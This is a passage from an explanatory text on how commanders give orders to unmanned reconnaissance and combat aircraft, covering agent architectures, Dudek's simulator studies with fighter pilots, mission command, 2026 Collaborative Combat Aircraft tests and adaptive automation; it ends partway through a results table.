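When ordered to "check this route", the onboard agent has to work out which autopilot and camera settings to use. Schulte and colleagues designed their agents around what they call the cognitive process. The design dates from the 2000s, but its steps are still a convenient way to trace how an agent carries out an order and where errors can occur.

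The agent uses two stores of knowledge. The developer writes the prior knowledge before the flight. It covers the kinds of object the agent may meet, the goals it may pursue, the actions it can take and how to operate the equipment. The agent builds up situational knowledge during the flight from sensor data and messages. The terms "belief" and "desire" come from psychology, but here a belief is a record in memory and a desire is a goal the developer has stored for possible use.

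| Step | Prior knowledge | Result on the second reconnaissance aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the situation | Environment models | Belief: low cloud hides the next two kilometres of road |
| Choose goals | Desires | Active goal: get a clear picture of that stretch |
| Plan | Action alternatives | Plan: descend, follow the road, take pictures, send them |
| Schedule | Instruction models | Instructions: a new height for the autopilot, a new angle for the camera |

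The agent repeats these steps as the situation requires, so a new belief about the cloud can change the plan halfway along the road.

### The answer to an order

The order reaches the agent as a message. Schulte and colleagues use a published standard for communication between software agents, which treats a request as a dialogue with fixed states:

1. **Request.** The commander sends the order.
2. **Evaluation.** The agent checks the task against its resources and replies "refuse", which ends the dialogue, or "agree".
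3. **Execution.** After agreeing, the agent is committed to the task and works on it.
4. **End.** The agent reports that it failed, reports that the task is done, or sends the result.

Suppose that checking the road takes 40 minutes and the aircraft has fuel for 35. The agent replies that it refuses the order, so the commander can send another aircraft at once. Without a reply, the commander could not tell a refusal from a slow start and would have to watch the map to see whether the aircraft turned towards the road. A guaranteed reply removes that work, which matters most to a commander looking after three aircraft and a helicopter.

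The guarantee holds only while the agent and the data link are working, so the cockpit software also needs a time limit after which it reports silence as a problem. "Agree" means only that the resources looked sufficient when the order arrived, and a headwind may make them insufficient. "Done" can also mislead, because an aircraft that has flown the whole route above the cloud may have sixty pictures that show only cloud. Dudek includes a success criterion in each order, which gives the agent a better check than distance flown before it reports "done".

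Schulte and colleagues point out that people also depart from the protocol by repeating messages and taking short cuts. A commander who says "check this route" twice over a noisy intercom may mean one order, but a program that treats each message as a new order could open a second dialogue and refuse the request because the fuel is already reserved for the first. A simple remedy is for the agent to reply that it has not understood and list the messages it expects. Working out what the person meant would be better, but that requires a model of how people behave in such dialogues, and the group regarded much of that problem as unsolved.

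An agent can also accept an order that it has misread. In Dudek's fighter simulator, pilots may leave parts of an order unspecified, and cockpit software fills them in. If the pilot selects an unidentified building, the software uses a fixed table to turn this into an order to investigate it. It chooses an ordinary camera by default and takes the flying height from the pilot's map settings, limited by the range of the sensor. This saves time, but a map setting left over from an earlier task could determine how closely an aircraft inspects the road.

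The same software checks orders against the weather and terrain. If the ordered height is above a layer of cloud, it finds the highest ground in the search area. It suggests flying lower if the cloud base is above that ground, and otherwise reports that the task is impossible. If the weather data were correct, this would catch the cloudy-valley problem before the aircraft set off, but it would not catch an order to check the wrong road, because that road may be easy to check. Pilots and air traffic controllers guard against such errors by reading instructions back, and an agent could do the same by answering "checking the north road from the bridge to the pass" instead of "agree".

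### From the camera picture to the autopilot

Once it has accepted the order, the agent needs to understand its surroundings. Schulte and colleagues illustrate this with collision avoidance. If the agent finds that its own aircraft and another are close together, at the same height and flying towards each other, it creates the belief "danger of collision". This belief activates the goal of avoiding a collision, so the agent selects the action "evade". An instruction model then translates "evade" into a new heading and height for the autopilot and switches on the autopilot modes that follow them.

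Every later step depends on the agent's first belief. An agent with models for roads, bridges and vehicles but none for floods may photograph a road under half a metre of water and record it as clear. The software displays no error message because it has worked as designed. Poor object recognition causes similar errors. If the agent mistakes a hut for a truck, it may waste fuel on a closer look, but if it mistakes a truck for a hut, it flies on and the commander never learns about the truck. Sending the commander any image that the software classifies with low confidence can help catch these errors, but not the ones it makes with high confidence.

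Interpretation also takes time, and a slow agent acts on outdated information. In *A Generic Cognitive System Architecture Applied to the UAV Flight Guidance Domain*, Brüggenwirth, Strenzke and colleagues describe a later stage of the Munich work, in which the commander of a transport helicopter delegates tasks to a pool of unmanned aircraft. The aircraft must photograph unknown vehicles along the route before any crewed helicopter passes them, and a photograph that arrives later is useless. In the first version of the software, matching the situation against stored rules took more than 90 per cent of the running time. A rewritten version did the matching roughly ten times faster. It also handled more than 200 threat sites in a test where the old version ran out of memory at 50.

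An agent's goals can conflict. *Human-UAV Co-operation Based on Artificial Cognition* (Meitinger and Schulte, 2009) describes an aircraft flying home through the range of an air-defence site that had shut down but might start up again. None of the aircraft's available actions would both take it home and get it out of range, so it turned away from the site three times and resumed its route home after each turn. These turns produced a curved path around the danger. Nobody had programmed this path, though a specialised route planner would have found a better one.

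Brüggenwirth and colleagues explain that the agent took whichever step looked best at that moment without projecting the consequences, so it could get stuck in loops. On the route check, an agent with the goals "see the road" and "stay clear of cloud" might descend, climb away and descend again until the aircraft ran short of fuel. Each move would look sensible on its own, and the commander might need several minutes to notice that the aircraft was making no progress.

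Planning ahead should prevent such loops. In the planner that Brüggenwirth and colleagues describe, each action has preconditions and expected effects. For example, taking a useful picture might require a clear view and a camera within range, and its effect would be a stored picture. The planner looks for a series of actions that satisfies all active goals and reports failure if it finds none within a set time. It assumes that nothing changes except through the listed effects of its actions, so if a valley is clear when the plan begins, the planner treats it as clear throughout.

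To detect when this assumption fails, the agent stores the state of the world it expects at each point in the plan. It compares this with the actual state, usually when it starts the next task, and makes a new plan if the two differ. It may also ask the operator what to do. This method detects changes that the aircraft can sense, such as cloud drifting across the road, but not a truck that drives onto the bridge after the aircraft has left. If the helicopter follows 25 minutes behind, its commander sees pictures of the road as it was 25 minutes earlier, so the agent's report should show the time of each picture.

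### When one of three aircraft drops out

Suppose the commander gives the whole route to the three aircraft as a team. The first takes the near stretch of road, the second takes the valley and the third takes the landing site. To keep such arrangements in order, Schulte and colleagues adopt a formula that the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings published in 1996, which builds co-ordination from four parts:

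- commitments, which are pledges to carry out a course of action;
- conventions, which state when an agent should reconsider a commitment;
- social conventions, which state how it should treat the others when its commitments change;
- local reasoning, which is each agent's own thinking about its actions and the related actions of others.

Halfway along the valley, the second aircraft loses oil pressure and can no longer complete its task. Its convention is to drop a commitment when it has completed the task or can no longer do so, so it drops this one. A social convention requires it to inform the others. No agent is now committed to the task, which activates the goal "ensure task coverage" in the other two agents.

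The first aircraft would have 15 minutes of fuel left after finishing its own work and flying home, and the third would have 25. The rest of the valley takes 18 minutes, so the third aircraft offers to do it, commits itself and tells the first. If both had enough fuel and committed themselves at the same moment, the goal "avoid redundant completion" would lead one to propose that the other cancel. Schulte and colleagues apply this goal only to unnecessary redundancy. A commander may want two aircraft to look at the landing site from different sides, and the order has to make that clear.

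Another goal, "do not overcharge team members", is meant to spread the work. In one of Meitinger and Schulte's examples, one aircraft has two tasks and another has none. The agent on the idle aircraft rates the other's workload as high and its own as low, proposes to take over one task and, once the other agrees, rates both workloads as medium. However, the number of tasks is a crude measure of workload. In the valley case, the two remaining aircraft have one task each and look equally free, although only one has the fuel to help. Meitinger and Schulte add that estimating a human team member's workload would need a more elaborate model.

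The team has now covered every task, but it may complete one too late. If the third aircraft finishes the valley first, it reaches the landing site 18 minutes late, and a helicopter that is 15 minutes away will arrive before anyone has looked at the site. The agents can avoid this only if they have the helicopter's arrival time and can plan with it. Brüggenwirth and colleagues also wanted agents that could plan within time limits, because the helicopter in their own mission could use one corridor only at certain times.

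A sudden crash is harder to handle than an oil leak, because the second aircraft sends no message. The other two still have a record of its commitment to check the valley, so neither takes over. One solution is to let commitments expire unless the aircraft that made them renews them every minute or so. If neither remaining aircraft could take over the valley, no rule for sharing work would help, and the team would have to tell the commander that part of the route would stay unchecked.

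Dudek's system uses a central planner, developed by colleagues, instead of having the aircraft negotiate with each other. The planner treats the problem like scheduling a workshop. The orders are the jobs, the aircraft are the machines, and the flight time between places, assuming a speed of 450 knots, is the changeover time between jobs. The planner searches for the plan that completes the mission soonest. The commander can add conditions, such as requiring a particular aircraft to take a particular task.

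A central plan gives the commander one thing to read, and aircrew seem to want that. Meitinger and Schulte had five experienced military aircrew work with one or three unmanned aircraft in a simulated mission. In interviews, the aircrew asked for fewer messages, a common agenda and a team hierarchy, although they also wanted team members to be free to depart from the leader's instructions when the situation required it. But the quickest plan can be less useful than a slower one, because it might leave the landing site until last to save four minutes of flying, unless the commander thought to add a condition.

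### What the commander can predict

Dudek required the software that controls each aircraft to behave sensibly in many different situations and to let the pilot follow what it was doing. In his view, knowing the agent's goals and actions helps the pilot do this more than knowing its exact flight path. Designs differ a good deal in how easy they are for the pilot to follow.

Individually, fixed rules are the easiest to predict. In the design by Brüggenwirth and colleagues, a rule that exactly matches the situation takes effect at once and suspends planning until its task is complete. Many of these rules come from manuals and operating procedures that pilots already know. But they are brittle. For example, a rule to climb when cloud appears ahead will make the aircraft climb even when it can see the road only from below the cloud. The group wanted to add a supervisor that would predict a rule's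 outcome and interrupt the rule if it worked against a higher goal.

With a planner that works from goals, the commander can predict the aircraft's goal but often not how it will get there. A hierarchical task planner is easier to follow because it uses stored recipes to break an order into steps. For example, it might always turn "check this route" into "fly to the start, follow the road, photograph each bridge, report". A commander who has learned the recipe knows what comes next, but the agent may be unable to proceed if no recipe fits.

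Dudek compares three ways of writing such behaviour down, using the reconnaissance of an area as the example. In a state machine, the designer has to define every permitted change from one state to another, and these multiply as the behaviour grows. A decision tree reaches each action through a chain of conditions, so even a simple sequence of steps needs extra conditions to keep it in order. Dudek chose a behaviour tree, in which each action or condition reports success, failure or "still running", and control nodes use these reports to select what happens next. A small tree for the valley could try these branches in order until one succeeds:

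1. If fuel is down to the reserve, fly home.
2. If cloud hides the road and there is room below it, descend.
3. Photograph the next stretch of road.

A commander can read this list and predict that an aircraft low on fuel will go home before taking another picture. The type of control node still matters. An ordinary node stays with the third branch and does not check the fuel again until that branch ends, while a reactive node repeats the earlier checks on every cycle. The two trees look almost the same on paper, but if the third branch takes ten minutes, an aircraft using the ordinary node can fly that long on an out-of-date fuel check.

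Dudek's full tree is much larger, with 68 purpose-built types of node and 346 nodes in all. It is too large for any pilot to remember, so he put the behaviour for each type of order in its own branch and could discuss the branches with pilots while he was designing them. Each aircraft also works only on the next unfinished order in its plan. This makes its behaviour easier to follow but sometimes wasteful. For example, an aircraft that passes over the landing site on its way to the bridge will not photograph the site if that order comes later in the plan. All the aircraft run the same tree, so in identical situations they behave identically and make the same mistakes.

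A learned policy is much harder to read. It is usually a neural network that has learned from many simulated flights which action to take in which situation, and its "rules" are millions of numbers. The commander can predict its behaviour only from experience and test results, which may be a poor guide to conditions not covered in training. One compromise is to restrict learning to a narrow job. Dudek's behaviour tree makes the main decisions and calls on separate modules for tasks such as planning a route or a search pattern. A learned module could do one of those tasks while the tree still determined when to use it.

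A language model could likewise be used only at the start, to translate the commander's sentence into one of the order types that the agent accepts. If the translation was right, the commander could predict the flight as well as before. The risk is that the model could produce a plausible but wrong order, such as turning "check the road past the bridge" into an order to stop at the bridge. A full read-back would therefore be even more important than with menus and buttons.

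### Software on current combat aircraft

The US Air Force buys its new Collaborative Combat Aircraft separately from the software that directs them, which it calls mission autonomy and which does roughly the job of the onboard agent. The service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six companies that can compete to supply the software over six years. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, also won production options for the first of two six-month competitions. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

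The news site ExecutiveGov reports that a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, keeps mission software separate from safety-critical flight systems, so the service can update the mission software without affecting the aircraft's airworthiness. The boundary lies roughly where instructions leave the agent. The mission software might send a heading, and the flight software would move the control surfaces to achieve it. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* adds that the software companies work from a common development kit, while the aircraft manufacturers are responsible for integrating the two kinds of software.

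The arrangement has worked in test flights. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes semi-autonomous flights with Collins software on General Atomics' prototype and Shield AI software on Anduril's. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's official web page, lists a flight in which the General Atomics aircraft carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours. On another flight, the Anduril aircraft switched in midair from Shield AI's Hivemind software to Anduril's own.

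In September, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the FQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters but that teaming trials were still to come. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported the first formation flight by several Collaborative Combat Aircraft, using Hivemind. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems also routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range. These are achievements in flying and co-ordination, but they provide little evidence of how well the software interprets a brief order from a busy pilot in another cockpit.

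The Air Force's contract announcement does not explain how any of the competing programs chooses its goals, or whether it uses rules, behaviour trees or learned policies. How a program chooses its goals may matter more to a commander than the choice of airframe. Keeping the flight software separate protects the aircraft from crashing because of a mission update, but the aircraft can still photograph the wrong road. Two programs could also respond differently to the same order. One might reject it because the fuel margin is thin, while the other accepts it. If the software can change between or during flights, the commander needs to know which program is running and how its behaviour differs from that of the previous one.

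## How the commander gives orders

The form of an order determines how much the commander decides in advance and how much the agent decides later, when the commander may not be watching. A commander could avoid most surprises by ordering every turn and camera angle, but would then be doing most of the agent's work. An order such as "Help the medical team" takes three seconds to say but leaves nearly every decision to the agent.

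Dudek distinguishes four forms of order, adapting a scheme that the human-factors researcher Christopher Miller published in 2016. An order can state a condition to bring about (a goal), a job to do (a task), the individual steps (actions), or rules and limits (a policy). The table shows how a commander might send the second reconnaissance aircraft to the valley in each form.

| Form | The order | What the commander keeps | What the commander gives up |
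|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Find out by 14:20 whether the valley road is open." | The question and the deadline | The method, including whether to look at the road at all |
| Task | "Check the valley road from the bridge to the pass and photograph every stretch." | The job, the place and the standard for finishing it | The path, the height, the camera settings and the response to cloud |
| Action | "Fly this line at 300 metres, camera 40 degrees down, one picture every ten seconds." | Nearly every decision | The time it takes to make those decisions, and any help from the agent if they turn out wrong |
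| Policy | "Stay at least 150 metres above the ground and east of the river." | The limits on any flight | Everything inside those limits |

If low cloud covers the middle of the valley, the aircraft with the action order follows it exactly, flying its line above the cloud and returning with pictures of cloud. The agent with the task order can descend or report that it cannot finish. The agent with the goal order can also fly to the pass and watch for vehicles leaving the valley. A truck coming out would show that the road was open, but if none comes, the commander may discover at 14:20 that the aircraft never looked at the road.

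A policy only rules actions out, so it cannot replace the other three forms of order. An aircraft could obey the policy in the table by circling east of the river at 500 metres until its fuel runs low, but it would find out nothing about the road. It needs another order to choose between permitted flights. Dudek therefore uses policies only as a supplement.

One policy in his own system does not quite fit this definition. It sets what an aircraft does when it has no order. A rule such as "when idle, return to the helicopter" directs the aircraft, so it is really a task with a condition attached. Like the other policies, though, it stays in force until the commander changes it, even as orders change.

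Because policies stay in force, the commander doesn't have to keep repeating them, but may forget them. "Stay east of the river" may make sense for the first flight and then prevent an aircraft from reaching a landing site on the west bank an hour later. Policies can also conflict with tasks, for example if the only clear view of the road is from 100 metres and a policy sets a minimum of 150. Dudek compares policies to rules of engagement, which subordinate commanders may not alter, so in his design the policy should take precedence over the task. The agent should name the policy when it refuses the task, or the commander may spend several minutes looking for a fault in the aircraft.

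### Task-based guidance

In task-based guidance, the commander gives a vehicle tasks instead of waypoints or control settings. Uhrmann and Schulte developed it in Munich for transport-helicopter missions much like the one in the example. Guiding several unmanned aircraft from the helicopter by waypoints had caused severe problems.

A commander who gives each of three aircraft twenty waypoints has sixty points to place, and a change in the helicopter's route can make most of them wrong. Waypoints also don't record what the commander hoped to see at each one, so an autopilot cannot detect that cloud has made a visit pointless. An agent given the task "check the valley road" has enough information to look for another view.

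In Dudek's version, an order has four parts: the type of task, the object it concerns, the criterion for success, and parameters such as height or direction of approach. The cockpit software can fill in whatever the commander leaves out. The commander can also choose how much of the scheduling to hand over:

- the software picks both the aircraft and the time;
- the commander picks the aircraft and the software picks the time;
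- the commander picks the aircraft and the order of its tasks;
- the commander fixes the aircraft and the exact time.

The first option suits a road that any of the three aircraft could check any time in the next half hour, while the last suits a landing site that someone must inspect five minutes before the helicopter arrives.

Orders can take effect at once or after a review. With a review, the software changes a copy of the mission plan, and the aircraft follow the old plan until the pilot activates the new one. This lets the pilot catch a slip or a misunderstanding, but it adds a step. It would make sense to skip the review when sending an aircraft around a cloud, and to require it when taking the only aircraft away from the landing site.

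### Calling a play

Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who helped develop the four-stage model, proposed a more flexible arrangement called a playbook. In American football, players learn a set of plays in training, so during a game they all know what to do from one short call. Whoever makes the call can also change a detail. In a playbook for unmanned vehicles, the commander and the software share a set of tasks, each with its possible sub-tasks, and the commander can specify as much or as little of a task as the situation allows.

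On the helicopter mission, "route check" could be one such play. A busy commander could call it by name and let the software plan everything. With more time, the commander could add that the second aircraft must take the valley and that no aircraft may fly below 200 metres, and the software would plan the rest around these instructions. The commander can therefore change the division of work from one order to the next. Dudek cites Miller and Parasuraman's work for the claim that such flexibility can reduce peaks in workload.

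The gain depends on someone having written the right play in advance, and a commander who finds a crowd of refugees on the bridge may have none that fits. The commander must also choose how much to specify, and must do so when busiest. A sensible default for each play would let the commander ignore that choice most of the time.

Rudnick and Schulte's scheme, scalable autonomy, is stricter because the commander must start by giving a complete task. The agent breaks it into sub-tasks, which the commander can then edit. For example, the agent might break "check this route" into "fly to the start, follow the road, photograph the bridge, report", and the commander could change the third sub-task to "circle the bridge twice".

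This rule helps because it ties every sub-task to a task. If the commander deletes "photograph the bridge", the agent can point out that the route check will then be incomplete. It could not do this if the commander had ordered the photograph as an isolated command. But sometimes a commander just wants an aircraft to move two kilometres to the left, and would find it irritating to have to invent a task first. Dudek's pilots wanted this kind of command very often.

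### Six designs for one cockpit

Dudek started with a design that had a fighter pilot, three unmanned aircraft and no agents, and changed it in steps until he reached his own. He gives a reason for replacing each earlier design, though some are much better than others.

Without agents, the pilot would have to run four aircraft with only conventional automation. Dudek calls this unrealistic because it would overload the pilot, harm the mission or both. He did not test this, but the trouble with waypoints in the helicopter supports his view.

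Putting an agent on each aircraft makes task-based guidance possible. The pilot still has to choose an aircraft for every order and coordinate the orders, which Dudek considers too much work in a fast and complicated mission. Task-based guidance might be enough at a slower pace, such as when a helicopter commander plans the route check on the ground and changes it twice in the air.

The next design adds a scheduler, which assigns the orders to aircraft. Heilemann and colleagues had tested one with fighter pilots in a simulator and found that the pilots delegated clearly better than when they planned the aircraft's work by hand. Dudek doubted that this would be enough, because the missions in that study were fairly predictable and the pilots still had to formulate every order. He may be right, but he had no evidence that the good result would not carry over to harder missions, and he kept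 a scheduler in his final design.

Goal-based orders would reduce the pilot's work further, since the agents would work out the tasks. Dudek rejected them because the pilot might find the aircraft's behaviour harder to follow, and because several studies had already shown that task-based guidance works. Neither reason shows that goal-based orders work worse, and he did not compare the two. An agent could also display its plan before acting, which would make its behaviour somewhat easier to predict if the pilot had time to read the plan. At the end of the thesis, Dudek recommends research on a similar approach, "effect-based guidance", in which the pilot states the effects that the team should achieve.

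In the fifth design, a proactive assistant in the cockpit suggests orders without being asked or gives them itself. The Munich group had long argued for this kind of assistant, which they called an associate system. Earlier studies suggested that it could improve mission performance and situation awareness and reduce workload. Pilots found most of its interventions helpful, but they found others superfluous or contrary to their own aims, and correcting these took extra work. Dudek therefore kept the assistance but stopped the assistant from acting on its own initiative.

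In Dudek's final design, "assisted task-based guidance", a cockpit agent completes the pilot's orders, assigns them to aircraft and points out problems in them. A plain scheduler flags only impossible orders, but this agent also flags possible orders that could be better, and it may suggest an improvement. It is a tool agent because it acts only in response to an order from the pilot.

If the commander forgets the landing site in the helicopter mission, the order-checking agent has no order about it to criticise, whereas a proactive assistant could point out the omission. Dudek's choice reduces unwanted interruptions but gives up some protection against forgetting, and his studies did not measure which matters more. A reasonable compromise would be to give the software the purpose of the mission and give the pilot a button for checking whether the plan has left anything out.

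### Four studies with fighter pilots

Eighteen German Air Force pilots took part in Dudek's four simulator studies. The six pilots in the second study were also among the eight in the third and fourth.

| Study | Pilots | What they did | What Dudek recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the system | 10 | One long combat mission with three unmanned aircraft and every function available | How they used each function, from interviews during a replay |
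| Rating of the system | 6 | A similar mission | Questionnaires |
| Ways of entering orders | 8 | Twelve missions each, using touch gestures, voice, gaze with buttons, or a free choice, with or without a second task | Success, errors, time and workload |
| Criticism or proposals | 8 | Two missions each, one with each kind of help | Success, errors, time, workload and ratings |

In the first study, Dudek counted 178 situations in which pilots used a function correctly, 39 in which they used one incorrectly, 22 in which they left a suitable function unused, and 2 in which they used one for an unintended purpose. These figures do not give an error rate, because he counted a run of similar correct uses as one situation.

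In 16 of the 39 mistakes, the pilot accepted a default height for a reconnaissance order that put the aircraft above the cloud, where it could not take useful pictures. In another 9, the scheduler chose a different aircraft from the one the pilot intended, and in 5 of those it gave the job to the pilot's own jet. So 25 of the 39 mistakes came from details that the pilots had left to the software. Leaving out details makes task-based orders quick, but it also seems to be how they most often go wrong.

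The pilots also cared a great deal about positioning their aircraft, which accounted for 56 of the 178 correct uses. They did this sometimes to get away from a threat and sometimes to be ready for the next job. In the second study, four of the six pilots asked for an "abort" command that would pull an aircraft out of danger immediately. Positioning and abort commands are closer to action orders than to tasks, and they would be slow to give in a system that offered only tasks.

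The six pilots in the second study gave mostly good ratings to the types of order and the ways of giving them. They thought it very important to be able to give some orders without a review. They were lukewarm about the aircraft's tactical behaviour, and most wanted more control over when they had to answer the system's questions. Because the study had only six pilots and didn't compare the system with another, their opinions are useful mainly as a list of things to fix.

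The third study compared ways of entering an order. The pilots had to send unmanned aircraft to attack vehicles before the vehicles crossed a river, but spare one type. The share of targets they dealt with varied little: 85.5 per cent with touch gestures, 84.8 per cent with voice, 81.7 per cent with gaze (looking at an object and pressing a button on the stick or throttle) and 83.9 per cent when they could choose the method. Not counting each pilot's first mission, they attacked the wrong type of vehicle five times with gestures, five times with gaze and never with voice.

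Given the choice, pilots spoke 75.9 per cent of their orders, although voice was not the fastest method. The median order took 9.1 seconds by voice, 8.9 by gesture and 10.4 by gaze. In each pilot's fastest tenth of orders, gaze took only 3.8 seconds, but it worked badly when objects were crowded together on the map, and pilots then tended to switch to voice. Pilots answered fewer radio calls in a second task while using voice, a problem that a helicopter commander who handles the radio would face constantly.

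Dudek suggests offering two very different methods, so that a pilot can switch when one of them fails. An earlier trial also supports offering two methods. Its ten officers and officer cadets did better with a touchscreen timeline when planning on the ground and better with voice in flight. The simulator did not move or vibrate, though, and a shaking cockpit might make touch gestures much less attractive.

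#### Criticism against proposals

The fourth study is the most relevant to the order-checking agent. Every 20 seconds a new group of objects appeared on the map, and the pilot had to choose two settings for an attack order so that it would hit every hostile object and no neutral ones. In one mission, the software proposed settings from the start. In the other, the pilot chose first, and the software criticised the choice if it could find a better one. Each mission had 24 groups, and the software gave wrong advice on 4 of them by design.

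| Result | Criticism | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Targets dealt with | 89.4% | 93.8% |
| Median time to set up an order | 10.6 s | 6.3 s |
| Wrong settings when the software was right | 2 of 136 | 3 of 136 |
| Wrong settings when the software was wrong | 3 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

Dudek expected criticism to help pilots cope with faulty software, because someone who has already worked out an answer should be harder to mislead. The pilots rated the critic's errors as more obvious, and he concluded from these ratings that criticism can improve the detection of system errors. The error counts do not support this conclusion, but they are also too small to show the opposite, since two more mistakes with the proposals would have made the counts equal.

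Some pilots also submitted settings that they could see were wrong so that the critic would supply the answer. This happened eight times. Once, the critic's answer was also wrong, and the pilot accepted it. Used this way, the critic works like the proposal system but more slowly, and the pilot loses the benefit of thinking first.

The task may have favoured proposals. The map displayed the expected effect of each setting, so pilots could check a proposal visually, and new groups kept appearing, so any delay hurt their performance. A commander deciding which aircraft should inspect the landing site has no such display and may have several minutes to think. Dudek recommends proposals for frequent, minor decisions and criticism for rare, important ones. That is plausible, but his experiment tested only frequent decisions under time pressure, so the advice about rare, important decisions still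 needs testing.

### Ordering by intent and acceptable risk

All of Dudek's designs except the goal-based one assume that the commander should name the task. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* for giving the machine more freedom. Many people in the debate about military robots call for "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues think this phrase implies a machine with little autonomy and a person who manages its every step. They argue that as the machines become more capable, the person's role moves from control to command.

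Their model is mission command, a philosophy that goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. The commander states the intent, sets a risk threshold and defines the outcome, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The German name is *Auftragstaktik*, from *Auftrag*, the word Dudek uses for his tasks. The two approaches are less alike than the names suggest, because an officer under mission command also learns the purpose of the operation and has a duty to use initiative.

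Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a casualty-evacuation vehicle. A task order might be "drive the two wounded to the field hospital along the river track". If the track is under water, the vehicle has to stop and ask, and its radio may not reach anyone in rugged terrain. An order by intent might be "get the two wounded to the field hospital within an hour, accept damage to the vehicle but no rough ground that could worsen their injuries, and stay out of the village". The vehicle could then choose a longer, smoother road without asking.

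In Dudek's terms, this combines a goal with policies. It is most useful when communication is poor and delay is dangerous, as is often the case in a medical evacuation. A commander who can reach three reconnaissance aircraft at any moment needs it less.

The risk threshold is the hardest part to put into practice. A human driver has some idea of what "no unnecessary risk" means with wounded people in the back. Software needs a more definite limit, such as a maximum slope or an acceptable chance of getting stuck. The limit must also specify whose risk counts, since a route that is safer for the wounded may be more dangerous for people on the road. One of Dudek's pilots asked for an adjustable level of acceptable risk for each aircraft. Another complained that an aircraft had flown within range of an air-defence site to pursue its task, although survival was supposed to come first. Even a simple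 ranking of priorities can fail, and an adjustable risk level would be harder to check.

Mission command also depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, which officers build through training and years of working together. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. A read-back can partly make up for the lack of this shared experience if the vehicle repeats the order and also states its plan, for example "I will take the north road, arriving in 50 minutes".

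### Orders in the 2026 flight tests

American tests in 2026 sent orders to real aircraft in several ways. *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) describes a demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base that combined a tablet with a beyond-line-of-sight data link so that an F-35 could command an MQ-20 Avenger, an unmanned General Atomics jet.

The US Navy used another MQ-20 on 10 September to test orders that people prepare before take-off. Ryan (2026) reports in *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* that planners set out each aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limits in an existing Navy planning system. New software, Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning, then translates the plan into instructions the aircraft can execute. The roles and timing resemble Dudek's tasks, and the authorities and limits resemble his policies.

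The Navy wants the software to work with many kinds of aircraft so that planners do not have to rewrite a plan for each one. Different programs may still respond differently to the same plan. Planners on the ground have time to find these differences, but a pilot in the air would not.

In early October an F-22 pilot gave orders in flight to a YFQ-44A, Anduril's Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives", which the aircraft's software carried out as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

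*US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) and *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) both repeat the Air Force's description of the pilot as an airborne "quarterback". The comparison fits Miller and Parasuraman's playbook well because a quarterback calls plays. However, "high-level directives" could equally mean goals or tasks, and the difference matters to a pilot who has to predict what the aircraft will do next. The flight showed that a fighter pilot can direct such an aircraft from the cockpit. The pilot had only one aircraft to direct, so never had to decide which one should take an order. Dudek added a scheduler because of the work involved in that decision.

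## Moving work between person and machine during a mission

On the way to the landing site, a helicopter commander may have little to do for ten minutes except watch three aircraft move across a map. Then, within a minute, one aircraft finds a truck on the bridge, the medical team asks for a new arrival time, and the pilot begins a difficult approach. A division of work that keeps the commander comfortably busy during the cruise will overwhelm them on the approach, and one designed for the approach will leave them almost nothing to do during the cruise.

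In a fixed division, each task stays with the person or machine the designer assigned it to. The crew always know who is doing what and can train for a single arrangement, but that arrangement will suit only part of the flight. In adaptable automation, the commander hands tasks to the machine or takes them back, as in Miller and Parasuraman's playbook. In adaptive automation, the software reassigns tasks, usually because it estimates that the commander has too much or too little to do.

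In an adaptable system, the commander decides when to hand over a task or take it back. This is useful because the commander often knows things that the software doesn't. For example, the pilot may have mentioned power lines near the landing site, so the commander wants to keep control of the camera covering that area. Commanders who hand over a task themselves also know that the software now has it. But handing over a task takes attention, and commanders usually need to do it when they have the least attention to spare. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that reduce work in quiet periods and add to it in busy ones. An adaptable system has this problem if the commander must press five buttons to get help during a landing approach.

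Adaptive software can help a commander who is too busy to ask for help or hasn't noticed the problem, but it can also take the commander by surprise. If the software takes over the third aircraft just as the commander is about to send it around the landing site to look for the power lines, the commander may give a conflicting order, or assume the software will do the check when that isn't in its plan. Getting a task back can be just as confusing if the aircraft is halfway through a turn and the commander has to work out why.

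### What surprise costs

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues measured some of this burden in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report from November 2025. Twenty-four Army aviators worked through four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulation. They had to keep a drifting circle on a target, balance fuel tanks, answer radio calls and respond to warning lights, all at once. Software could do any of these tasks with a score of about 80 per cent. When its estimate of the pilot's workload passed an upper limit, the software picked the task whose removal would help most.

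In two sessions, the software only suggested the change, and the pilot decided. In the other two, the software took over the task, and the pilot could not refuse or take it back. One session of each kind included a panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits. The simulation paused periodically so that the pilots could answer questions about what was happening.

| Average score | Software suggests | Software takes over |
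|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation, no panel | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Understanding the situation, with panel | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Reading the current state, no panel | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Reading the current state, with panel | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Radio task, no panel | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Radio task, with panel | 76.7 | 40.8 |

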